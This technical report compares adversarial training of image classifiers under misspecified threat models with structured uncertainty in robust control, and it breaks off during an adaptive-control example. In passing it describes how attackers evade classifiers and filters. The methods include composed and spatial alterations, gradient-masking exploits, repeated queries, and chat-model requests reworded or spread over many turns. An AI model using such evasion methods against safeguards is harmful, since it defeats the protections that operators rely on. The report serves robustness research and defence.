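# Adversarial Training When the Threat Model Is Wrong: Transfer to Unforeseen Attacks

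## Threat models, adversarial training and the ways a threat model can be wrong

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system withstand inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. The designer specifies which alterations an attacker may make, searches among them for the most damaging ones, and trains the system to answer correctly on those too. A real attacker has no reason to keep to the designer's list, so people who build image classifiers, game-playing programs and chat models need to know how much protection remains when an attacker departs from it. Control engineers faced a version of this problem earlier, with physical disturbances instead of attackers.

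Researchers call an input of this kind an adversarial example. In the standard demonstration, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) correctly labels a photograph of a cat. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the altered picture a dog. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the name and with showing that deep neural networks have the same weakness. Attackers have since defeated most of the proposed defences. NIST counts adversarial training among the three types of defence that have held up, though it requires a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

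In security engineering, a threat model is the designer's statement of what an attacker may do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that it should specify the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and possible inputs, as well as who moves first and whether the game repeats. They complained that most papers on defences studied toy games with no link to a particular security problem. One of their counterexamples is a streamer trying to get a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping, a larger background or a camera pointed at a television, so the streamer can change the video a great deal as long as the fight stays watchable.

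### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output, until the average loss over many examples is low. The loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

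min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, x is an input, y is its correct label, and E is the average over inputs and labels. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that the threat model allows. For each input, the formula takes the largest loss that any x′ in S(x) produces, and training chooses θ to make the average of these losses as small as possible.

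A designer can go wrong in choosing S(x), which happens before training, or in the attack procedure that searches for the maximum inside S(x). The search is needed because nobody can, in general, compute that maximum exactly for a neural network.

Mądry and colleagues searched S(x) with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The procedure starts at a random point in S(x) and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. It moves every value one step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls any value that has left S(x) back to the boundary. After several rounds, the network trains on the resulting picture with its correct label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps per picture. The trained network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with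 95.2 percent for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly, was 45.8 percent.

If training makes the loss small for every x′ in S(x), no permitted alteration fools the classifier, however the attacker searches for one. This guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside S(x).

### What a norm ball contains

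For images, designers usually choose a norm ball as the perturbation set, which contains every image whose distance from x is at most a fixed budget. Three measures of distance are common. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes to individual values. L2 squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root, as in ordinary geometry. L-infinity takes only the largest single change. In CIFAR-10 research the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust classifiers with ordinary ones, still uses both.

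A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, three alterations compare as follows.

| Alteration | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Within L-infinity 8/255? | Within L2 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | yes | no |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| A black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 | 96 | no | no |

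For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3072 values, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget allows changing one colour channel of one pixel by 0.5, which the L-infinity budget does not, so neither ball contains the other.

The last row describes a picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moved sideways by one pixel. A column of 32 pixels flips from black to white, so 96 values change by 1 each. A person sees the same picture. The L-infinity change is nearly 32 times the budget, although the L1 total almost equals that of the first row, where the change is spread thinly over the whole picture instead of concentrated in a single column.

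That edge is an extreme case, but photographs behave similarly. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted the entire CIFAR-10 test set and found that none of the resulting images was valid under the norm-based threat models.

### Source, target and coverage

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put the mismatch into precise terms. They define a threat model N as a rule that assigns to every input x a set N(x) of altered inputs, with x itself always among them. The adversarial risk of a classifier f under N is the average worst-case loss:

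R_N(f) = E [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

The source threat model S is the one the designer uses in training. The target threat model T describes the attacker the system actually meets. Coverage holds when T(x) lies inside S(x) for almost every input x, which means the designer has allowed for everything the attacker can do to those inputs.

Suppose that for some picture S(x) contains four versions, on which the classifier's losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and that T(x) contains only the first three. The worst loss under S is 0.9 and the worst under T is 0.4. Striking items off a list can lower its maximum or leave it alone, but cannot raise it. Since this holds for every picture, it holds for the average:

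if T(x) ⊆ S(x) for almost every x, then R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f)

Therefore, if a designer reduces the risk under S below some tolerance, the risk under T is also below it, even if the designer does not know T.

Coverage is sufficient but not necessary. A classifier may do well on alterations outside S(x) because training has changed how it responds to inputs generally. Robustness gained indirectly like this is called transfer, and the inequality does not help predict it.

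In practice the designer does not know R_S(f) either, and has only the average worst-case loss on the m examples at hand. Write r_S(f) for that average. Dai and colleagues split the distance between it and the risk that matters into two parts:

R_T(f) − r_S(f) = [R_T(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_S(f) − r_S(f)]

The second bracket is the sample part, the error from having seen m examples instead of the whole population. Collecting more photographs normally shrinks it. The first bracket is the threat-model part, which is zero or negative under coverage. Without coverage it can be large, and more photographs altered in the same ways would include no examples of the alterations that cause it. Dai and colleagues bound this part by how much the network's internal features vary across the target set.

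The phrase "unforeseen attack" has two meanings in this literature. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attack that the designer of the defence did not know about and that leaves the correct label unchanged. It gives the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Dai and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases where the target threat model is a strict superset of the source threat model, so the attacker can do everything the designer planned for and more. Under this definition, the target risk can never be lower than the source risk.

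The two definitions differ for an attacker who can only shift pictures by a pixel. Kang and colleagues count this as an unforeseen attack on a classifier trained with L-infinity noise. Dai and colleagues count it only if the attacker can also add the noise, so their experiments test each new attack in union with the old one. The rest of this report follows Kang and colleagues, for whom an unforeseen attack is one outside the source threat model that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Their definition suits attackers such as the boxing streamer, who has no use for invisible noise.

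### Five kinds of misspecification

| What the designer misjudged | Source threat model | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget | L-infinity changes up to 8/255 | makes changes up to 12/255 |
| Shape of the set | L-infinity changes up to 8/255 | shifts the picture by one pixel |
| Composition | a colour change or pixel noise, one at a time | changes the colours, then adds the noise |
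| Form of interaction | one message, judged alone | sends a hundred rewordings, or spreads a request over ten turns |
| Goal | a wrong label | makes the system take far longer to answer |

Errors in the size of the perturbation budget are the easiest to measure. Dai and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 47.5 percent at that budget and 28.1 percent at 12/255. Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy held up to that value and fell sharply just beyond it.

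A very large budget is not a workable remedy. As Mądry and colleagues also point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The set of allowed pictures must be small enough that the correct label still applies to every picture in it. Even moderate budgets reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* finds robust CIFAR-10 classifiers 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

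In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a wrong shape did more harm than a wrong size. The network that had kept 28.1 percent accuracy at 12/255 fell to 4.4 percent when the attacker could also warp the picture's geometry slightly. Attackers outside the laboratory often make changes that don't fit the assumed shape. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. Testing practice is changing in response, at least by covering more norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for robustness tests, runs L1 and L2 attacks alongside L-infinity ones on ten classifiers from a public L-infinity leaderboard, and reports worst-case failures that the single-norm test misses.

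A threat model that covers each attack alone does not cover the attacks in sequence. Two rounds of L-infinity noise, each within 8/255 of the picture it starts from, can end 16/255 away from the original. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined L-infinity noise with changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. An L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.0 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures scored 30.8 percent against hue, saturation and noise combined, and 3.7 percent against all six changes in an order chosen by the attacker. Part of that loss is an error of shape, since the classifier had never trained on hue or rotation. Changing the order of the attacks isolates the rest. The classifier scored 10.8 percent against the same six in random order, so choosing the order well removed about two thirds of the remaining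 accuracy.

These three errors all concern the contents of T(x), and the coverage inequality applies to them directly. Errors about the form of interaction need an extra step. If a classifier gives fixed answers and is right everywhere in S(x), repeated tries inside S(x) don't help an attacker. Few systems are that accurate, and many give varying answers. Suppose a filter stops 99 attempts in 100 and attempts succeed independently. A designer who runs each attack once records an attack success rate of 1 percent, but an attacker with 100 tries gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63 percent. Attackers can also learn from repeated queries. According to NIST, attackers who can see only a classifier's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade it. In a conversation, the input also grows, because the tenth message arrives together with the previous nine. A perturbation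 set defined around single messages excludes such inputs.

The inequality does not cover the last error, a mistake about the attacker's goal. Dai and colleagues compare two risks that use the same loss, and a different goal means a different loss. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, which aim to disrupt a service instead of obtaining a wrong prediction. A classifier could label every input in S(x) correctly and still be vulnerable to such an attack. Even among attacks on the label, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer from one who accepts any wrong answer.

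A threat model could also be wrong in a sixth way, by misjudging what the attacker knows. Adversarial training usually avoids this mistake because the PGD attack used in training has full access to the network, and an attacker with less access has no additional inputs to choose from.

### A weak attack inside the correct set

A classifier can also fail when the threat model is right, because the attack procedure missed some of the classifier's errors. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish the true adversarial risk from the risk that a particular attack reveals. They call the difference the classifier's obscurity to that attack. An attack can overlook a bad input but cannot produce a loss above the maximum, so the difference is never negative and the attack never overestimates the true risk.

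Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a one-step attack at a large budget instead of PGD. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produced but showed no robustness to PGD, even though both attacks used the same perturbation set.

The best-known cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient at an input does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples, so gradient-based attacks fail and the classifier looks robust. Rounding steps, added randomness and very long chains of computation can all cause it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model stated in its original paper. Adversarial training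 with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on gradient masking, though they noted that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

Signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks beating multi-step attacks, random guessing finding errors that the gradient misses, and attacks succeeding no more often with a much larger budget. The reliable test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that combines a network's judgements of noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. Under a standard set of attacks, the defence had 62 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and bypassed the step that masked it, robust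 accuracy fell to 11 percent with the same budget of 8/255.

The first version of their own attack had a bug that illustrates the other kind of error. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so after k stages the change could reach k × 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the creators of the defence, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program evaluates them against the original data. The same check can be used to classify failures in general. If the input that fools the classifier lies in S(x), the search or the training fell short, and if it lies outside, the threat model failed to cover it.

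The two problems can also occur together. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift of a picture. A designer who corrects the shape of the set by adding rotations may therefore also need a new search procedure. Reports of transfer call for the same caution. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained on L-infinity changes, stayed quite accurate under L2 changes as large as 4.5, but they used only PGD in that test. Either real transfer or masked gradients would produce a high score against a single gradient-based attack.

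## Structured and unstructured uncertainty in control, and what carries over to adversarial training

Control engineers design controllers for machines they know only approximately. Since the early 1980s, they have described this uncertainty either by its size alone or by its size and where it enters the system. A robustness guarantee based on one description can be far too cautious or badly wrong when the real error fits the other.

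### Feedback and the nominal model

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes its next reading. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, and they design the controller using equations for the plant, called the nominal model. The equations are never exactly right, because measurements are inexact and engineers often prefer a simple model to an accurate one they cannot work with. Scherer explains in *Theory of Robust Control* that engineers call this mismatch between the model and the plant "uncertainty", although only their knowledge of the plant is uncertain, not the plant or the model.

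Feedback can turn a small mismatch into a large failure, because the loop's output returns as its input. This is why a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker. A loop is stable if disturbances die away. A controller that performs well on the nominal model may not keep the real plant stable. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) cites John Doyle's 1978 result that controllers from the leading optimal design method of the time could lose stability after arbitrarily small changes to the plant.

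Robust control replaces the single model with a set of possible plants and asks whether one controller keeps all of them stable. To answer, engineers separate what they know from what they do not. They gather the nominal plant, the controller and the connections between them into one system M, and put the unknown error into a perturbation D (usually written Δ in the literature). The two systems feed each other. D receives the signal u from M and returns v = Du, and M receives v and produces u = Mv. Together these equations give

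(I − MD) u = 0

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every signal unchanged. If I − MD has an inverse, the only solution is u = 0, and the loop stays at rest unless something outside disturbs it. If it has no inverse, the loop can carry signals of any magnitude that sustain themselves. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call the loop unstable in that case. A matrix lacks an inverse exactly when its determinant is zero, so the engineer needs to know whether any allowed D makes det(I − MD) equal to zero.

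Real machines respond differently to slow and fast signals, so engineers repeat the check at every frequency. Passing at every frequency guarantees stability. Many publications also assert the converse. Scherer warns that it can fail in unusual cases, though it holds for almost all kinds of uncertainty that matter in practice.

### A test based on size alone

The size of a matrix here means its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Under unstructured uncertainty, D may be any matrix whose size is below a stated bound. This suits a model whose errors the engineer cannot locate. In Scherer's account of how such a bound arises, an engineer feeds sine waves into a plant and records its response, which gives a scatter of possible values at each frequency. The scatter is hard to describe mathematically, so the engineer covers it with a disc centred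 on the nominal value. The disc usually grows with frequency because models tend to be poor at predicting fast motion.

Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, states the test for this case. The loop is stable for every D of size below 1 if and only if

‖M‖∞ ≤ 1

where ‖M‖∞ is the largest size that M reaches at any frequency. (Despite the subscript, this is a different quantity from the L-infinity distance between two pictures.) If the bound on D is r instead of 1, the condition becomes ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1/r.

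Half of this result is the small-gain theorem. One trip round the loop multiplies a signal by at most the size of M times the size of D, so the signal shrinks on every trip if that product is below 1. For the other half, Scherer constructs a destabilising D whenever M is too large at some frequency. He finds the signal that M amplifies most and chooses a D that turns M's output back into that signal. This works because D may be any matrix, so it can map any signal to any direction.

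In most machines the error is more constrained. According to Doyle, practical uncertainty generally consists of several separate errors, such as inexact coefficients in the equations and unmodelled behaviour in particular components. Under structured uncertainty, D has non-zero entries only in blocks along its diagonal, with one block for each error. One of Scherer's examples is two masses joined by a spring, where the engineer knows each mass and the spring's stiffness to within 20 percent, so three real numbers describe all the uncertainty about the plant.

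The norm test still gives a valid guarantee here, because it covers all matrices within the size limit, including block-diagonal ones. But the destabilising D in the proof may have nonzero entries where the real plant's error has only zeros. Doyle called the test potentially "arbitrarily conservative", because M can have an enormous norm even when no error of the permitted structure and size destabilises it.

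### The structured singular value

To replace the norm, Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced the structured singular value, written μ:

μ(M) = 1 / min { size of D : D has the assumed structure and det(I − MD) = 0 }

If no D of that structure makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest D that does, so a smallest error of size 2 gives a μ of 0.5. Doyle's structured test has the same form as the norm test. The loop is stable for every D of the assumed structure with size below 1 if and only if μ(M) is at most 1 at every frequency.

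The value of μ depends on the assumed structure as well as on M. If D may be any matrix, μ equals the largest singular value of M and the norm test returns. If D must multiply every signal by the same number, μ equals the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among M's eigenvalues. For any structure between these extremes,

spectral radius of M ≤ μ(M) ≤ largest singular value of M

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, derive these limits from the general rule that enlarging the set of permitted perturbations cannot lower μ. A guarantee for the larger set therefore holds for the smaller one, but not necessarily the other way round, as in the coverage inequality of Dai and colleagues.

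### One matrix under two assumptions

Let M be the constant matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]. Its first output is half the first input plus ten times the second input, and its second output is half the second input. Since M is constant, we don't need to check it at different frequencies.

Write D as [[a, b], [c, d]]. Multiplying out gives

det(I − MD) = 1 − 0.5a − 0.5d − 10c + 0.25(ad − bc)

If D is diagonal, b and c are zero and the expression factors into (1 − 0.5a)(1 − 0.5d), which is zero only when a or d equals 2. So the loop tolerates every diagonal D of size below 2, and μ is 0.5. The large entry in M has no effect, because a diagonal D never carries the first output back to the second input.

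If D can be any matrix, its cross-coupling entry c can be nonzero, which opens that path. When the other three entries are zero, the determinant is 1 − 10c, so c = 0.1 is enough to make it zero, and the loop fails.

| Perturbation D | Size of D | det(I − MD) | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = d = 1.9, no cross-coupling | 1.9 | 0.0025 | stable |
| a = 2, all else zero | 2 | 0 | unstable |
| b = 1.9, all else zero | 1.9 | 1 | stable |
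| c = 0.1, all else zero | 0.1 | 0 | unstable |

The largest singular value of M is about 10.02, so the norm test guarantees stability only for D of size below 0.0998, about a twentieth of what the loop tolerates when D is diagonal. If the entry 10 were 1,000, the diagonal tolerance would still be 2, but the norm test would guarantee only about 0.001. Raising that entry further makes the test arbitrarily conservative.

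Suppose the plant's two channels are separate and each has an error of up to 1. An engineer relying on the norm test would have to reject this controller, even though it would tolerate errors almost twice as large. Redesigning it to handle cross-coupling that doesn't exist would probably reduce performance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed this kind of loss in linear systems in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. They found that it is small when the control inputs can steer every part of the system well, and large when disturbances can strongly excite some part of it.

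Suppose a shared power supply lets the first channel leak into the second with strength 0.1. An engineer who assumed a diagonal D has a guarantee for errors up to size 2, yet the loop fails at a twentieth of that size. The calculation is correct for diagonal D, but the leak gives the real D an off-diagonal entry, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Even an engineer with the right structure can go wrong by testing the errors one at a time. In another of Scherer's examples, a plant has two actuators whose strengths are off by the fractions δ₁ and δ₂. If either error is zero, the other can take any value above −1 without destabilising the loop. When both vary, stability also requires

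1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101 δ₁δ₂ > 0

If one actuator is too strong by r and the other too weak by r, the left side is 1 − 101r², which reaches zero at r ≈ 0.0995. Two 10 percent errors in opposite directions therefore destabilise the loop. Hsiung and colleagues measured a similar effect in image classifiers, which failed far more often when alterations were combined.

For Scherer's plant, unlike for the matrix above, ignoring the structure does not make the test more conservative. The norm of M is √101, about 10.05, and its reciprocal is the same 0.0995. How conservative the norm test is therefore depends on both the plant and the structure of the error.

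### Searching for failures and proving that there are none

For larger problems, engineers usually cannot compute μ exactly, so they work with a lower and an upper bound. A search for a small destabilising D gives the lower bound. Doyle notes that this search can stop at a local optimum, which is a real failure but perhaps not the smallest one.

The upper limit on μ comes from changing the signals' units. Let Q be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If D is diagonal, replacing M by QMQ⁻¹ leaves μ unchanged but can change the largest singular value, which is never below μ. In the matrix example, setting the diagonal entries of Q to 1 and 1,000 shrinks the large entry of M from 10 to 0.01. The largest singular value falls to 0.505, which guarantees stability for every diagonal D of size below 1.98, slightly under the true limit of 2.

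Finding the best Q is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck at a local optimum. With three or fewer separate blocks of complex numbers, the best Q gives μ exactly. With more blocks, the two limits never differed by more than about 15 percent in Doyle's numerical experiments. But the upper limit can be much too high when several of the errors are real numbers, such as errors in mass or stiffness.

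The lower limit comes with a specific perturbation that destabilizes the loop, while the upper limit rules out any destabilizing perturbation below a certain size, including those nobody has tried. An attack on an image classifier can provide only the first kind of evidence, a specific perturbation that causes a failure.

### Norm balls, rotations and fog

Parrilo traces a line of fields from robust statistics in the 1960s through robust control in the 1980s to robust machine learning. His lecture does not match particular kinds of control uncertainty to particular attacks on images. The matching below is an interpretation, not an established result.

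A norm ball resembles unstructured uncertainty. An L-infinity ball limits only how much each pixel value can change, and lets them all change independently. Like the disc around a measured frequency response, the ball is used partly for convenience, since PGD can easily project points back into it.

Rotation and fog resemble structured uncertainty because the designer knows the form of the change but not its strength. A rotation alters most of the pixels in a photograph, but the angle alone determines every change. Simulated fog likewise depends on a few quantities, such as its density.

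The matrix example suggests two risks. A designer who trains on a norm ball may reduce the classifier's accuracy by making it resist noise patterns that no attacker or camera would produce. Training only on rotations may produce a classifier that handles large rotations but fails under slight noise, just as the loop with M survives a diagonal error of 1.9 but fails under a cross-coupling of 0.1. The example does not show how large either effect is in a neural network. Training on both sets may not solve the problem, because robustness to one kind of alteration can reduce robustness to another.

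### Limits of the comparison

A diagonal matrix of size 0.05 is also one of the unrestricted matrices of size 0.05, so the unstructured set covers the structured set of the same size. But a visible rotation of a picture usually lies far outside the standard norm ball, as does the edge shifted by one pixel, so training on the ball is not a cautious substitute for training on rotations. Enlarging the ball would not solve this, because an L-infinity ball that contained the shifted edge would contain every possible picture.

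Control engineers avoid this difficulty by measuring each error on its own scale. In what Scherer calls pulling out the uncertainties, they rewrite the plant so that each uncertain quantity, such as a stiffness, becomes a separate block of D. A 20 percent error in the stiffness then counts as 20 percent, however much it changes the motion of the machine. The equivalent for pictures is to limit a rotation in degrees instead of pixel values. This helps only if the designer has thought of rotation in advance.

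The control tests also give stronger guarantees than adversarial training can. Doyle's two conditions are necessary and sufficient, so each one determines whether a system tolerates every perturbation in an infinite set, whereas adversarial training only searches for harmful perturbations. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) encountered this limitation in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, where they used PGD to test feedback loops with neural-network controllers. They searched for a starting state from which the system would not settle back to rest. Finding one such state shows that a region is unsafe, but proving a region safe would have required finding the global maximum of a function that may have many local maxima, which PGD cannot guarantee.

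Much of control's advantage over adversarial training comes from its use of linear models. Lee and colleagues applied adversarial training to linear control and derived a formula for the worst disturbance. They note that most problems in adversarial machine learning have no such formula. Even in linear control, exact conditions can be hard to compute; μ, for example, is. But a loose upper bound on μ can still prove that a system is robust, whereas a failed attack is only evidence of robustness.

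An adversarial image also differs from an error in the plant, and is closer to an outside disturbance. Doyle treats outside disturbances and perturbations of the plant as entirely different types of uncertainty, because a perturbation of the plant can make a stable system unstable. In a feedback loop, the effects of an error feed back into the system, so a small error can produce ever larger motion, whereas an altered image passes through the classifier only once.

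Doyle connects the two types mathematically. Suppose an engineer wants outside disturbances to cause only limited errors, even when the plant differs from its model. This requirement is equivalent to stability of a loop with an extra, fictitious block in D that feeds the error back in as a disturbance. A plant whose model has a single unstructured error thus becomes a structured problem with two blocks. The equivalence applies to linear systems with energy limits on the disturbance and the error, and a wrong label is not an error of that kind.

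Some attackers do close a feedback loop. In *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design*, Glenn and Reid (2026) consider an attacker who adds malicious feedback to a control system like those that run power grids, gas pipelines and water systems. Here D is the attacker's own device, and the stability margin that engineers compute is also the size of the smallest attack that could work. Glenn and Reid show that an attack of exactly this size brings the system only to the edge of stability, where a nonlinear system may remain stable even when its linear approximation does not. They prove that a slightly stronger attack destabilises a broad class of nonlinear systems.

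### Controllers trained against an adversary

Designing a controller to make μ as small as possible is called μ-synthesis. The usual method, DK-iteration, is named after the scaling matrix (D in control papers, Q above) and the controller K. It alternates between finding the best controller for a fixed scaling matrix and finding the best scaling matrix for a fixed controller. Both steps are manageable, but as Doyle observed, alternating between them does not always lead to the best pair.

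The standard method needs the equations of the plant. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) develops a version that needs only a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. Here two programs learn against each other. One controls the plant and tries to keep both the motion and the control effort small. The other, the adversary, injects disturbances to make them large, with a penalty for the size of each disturbance. The algorithm finds the adversary's best response to the current controller before it improves the controller, much as adversarial training finds a damaging picture before it updates the network.

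The scaling matrix brings the structure of the uncertainty into this game by weighting each disturbance channel. In the first round it is the identity matrix, so the controller trains as if the uncertainty were unstructured. Later rounds adjust the matrix by changing its entries slightly and measuring the effect in simulation.

Keivan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated masses joined by a spring, with a separate uncertainty of 25 percent in each of the two control inputs. After five rounds, which took about 25 minutes on a laptop, the upper limit on μ was within 2 percent of the value that the standard method reached with full knowledge of the equations. This is good evidence that an adversary can train a controller against a structured set, but the test covered only one small linear system, and the algorithm has no proof of convergence. A guarantee also needs an estimate of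 the worst-case gain that is never too low. The simulator-based estimate tends to be too low, so Keivan and colleagues added a small margin.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) combines an adversarial search with a proof. The plant is a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. The motor's maximum torque is barely enough to hold the rod horizontal against gravity.

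A second network, trained alongside the controller, assigns each state of the system a number resembling stored energy. In the stability experiment, this number must never rise from one time step to the next, whatever the permitted error does. If this condition holds throughout the region where the number is below a chosen level, the system cannot leave that region. In each round of training, PGD searched for states and errors that violated the condition, and both networks trained on them. The region grew after PGD found no violations for several rounds in a row. After training, the verification program α,β-CROWN checked the whole region by computing guaranteed bounds on the condition instead of sampling points.

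Junnarkar and colleagues ran separate experiments for two declared uncertainty sets. One contained outside disturbances of up to 10 percent of the motor's maximum torque. The other contained any error in the delivered torque of up to 25 percent of the commanded torque at each moment. This error is structured in its location, since it can enter only at the motor, but the engineer doesn't need to know its form. The results are areas in the plane of angle and angular speed, so a larger area means the guarantee holds for a wider range of starting states.

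| Method | Area with outside disturbance | Area with torque error |
|---|---|---|
| Older method based on matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| α,β-CROWN, energy function trained | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, energy function and controller trained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final certified area is 78 times that of the older method in the disturbance experiment and 10 times in the torque-error experiment, but most of the improvement came from better verification. In the disturbance experiment, α,β-CROWN already certified 51 times the older area with the original controller and energy function. Adversarial training then enlarged the area by about half. In the torque-error experiment, it added 35 percent.

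The disturbance experiment also measures the gap between a failed search and a proof. After training, PGD found no violation in a region of area 13.1, while the verifier certified an area of 12.5. The remaining 0.6 may be safe, since the verifier's bounds are not exact, but nobody has proved it. In this example, the search result was close to what the verifier could confirm. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the controller adds two more, so this is weak evidence about searches over the 3,072 values of an image.

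The certificates hold only for the declared sets and the equations of the simulated pendulum. The simulation fixes the mass, length and damping exactly, gives the controller perfect readings of angle and speed, and advances in steps of a hundredth of a second. Neither certificate covers an outside disturbance and a torque error together, because each experiment included only one of them. A longer rod, a biased sensor or a delayed motor response would also fall outside both sets. The delay would be an example of unmodelled dynamics, which destabilised the adaptive controllers that Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated in the 1980s.

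## Adaptive controllers destabilised by dynamics left out of the model

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. Engineers use it when they know the form of a plant's equations but not the values of their parameters. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers keep the loop stable under certain assumptions about the plant. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could become unstable when the plant contained a fast component missing from the equations.

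### A controller that tunes itself

In their simulated example, the designer assumes that the plant's output y responds to the control input u according to the first-order equation dy/dt = −ay + bu, but doesn't know the true values, a = 1 and b = 2. With these values, the equation has the transfer function 2/(s+1), which gives the response to sine waves of every frequency.

The designer also chooses a reference model, which describes how the output should respond to a command r. Here it is 3/(s+3), or dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The controller applies u = k_y y + k_r r, and with gains of k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 the first-order plant would behave exactly like the reference model. The controller has to find these gains from the error e = y_m − y, using the adaptation law

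dk_y/dt = y e and dk_r/dt = r e

If the output and the command are both positive but the output is too low, both products are positive, so both gains rise and the controller applies a larger input.

The stability proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree exactly and knew an upper limit on its number of poles. Poles are the values of s that make a transfer function's denominator zero, and zeros are those that make its numerator zero. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, so 2/(s+1) has relative degree 1.

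Relative degree determines how far the plant's response lags behind a fast sine-wave input. In a plant like this one, each pole adds up to 90 degrees of lag, or a quarter of a cycle. Knowing the relative degree let the designer arrange the loop so that the part turning gain errors into output errors never lagged by more than 90 degrees. Engineers call such a part strictly positive real. Its output moves mostly in step with its input, so the product of the two is positive on average, and the adaptation law has a similar property. Two such parts cannot sustain a growing oscillation between them, however strongly either one amplifies, so the proofs needed a limit on lag but not on amplification.

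### How a steady oscillation drives up the gains

The plant in the simulation was actually

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

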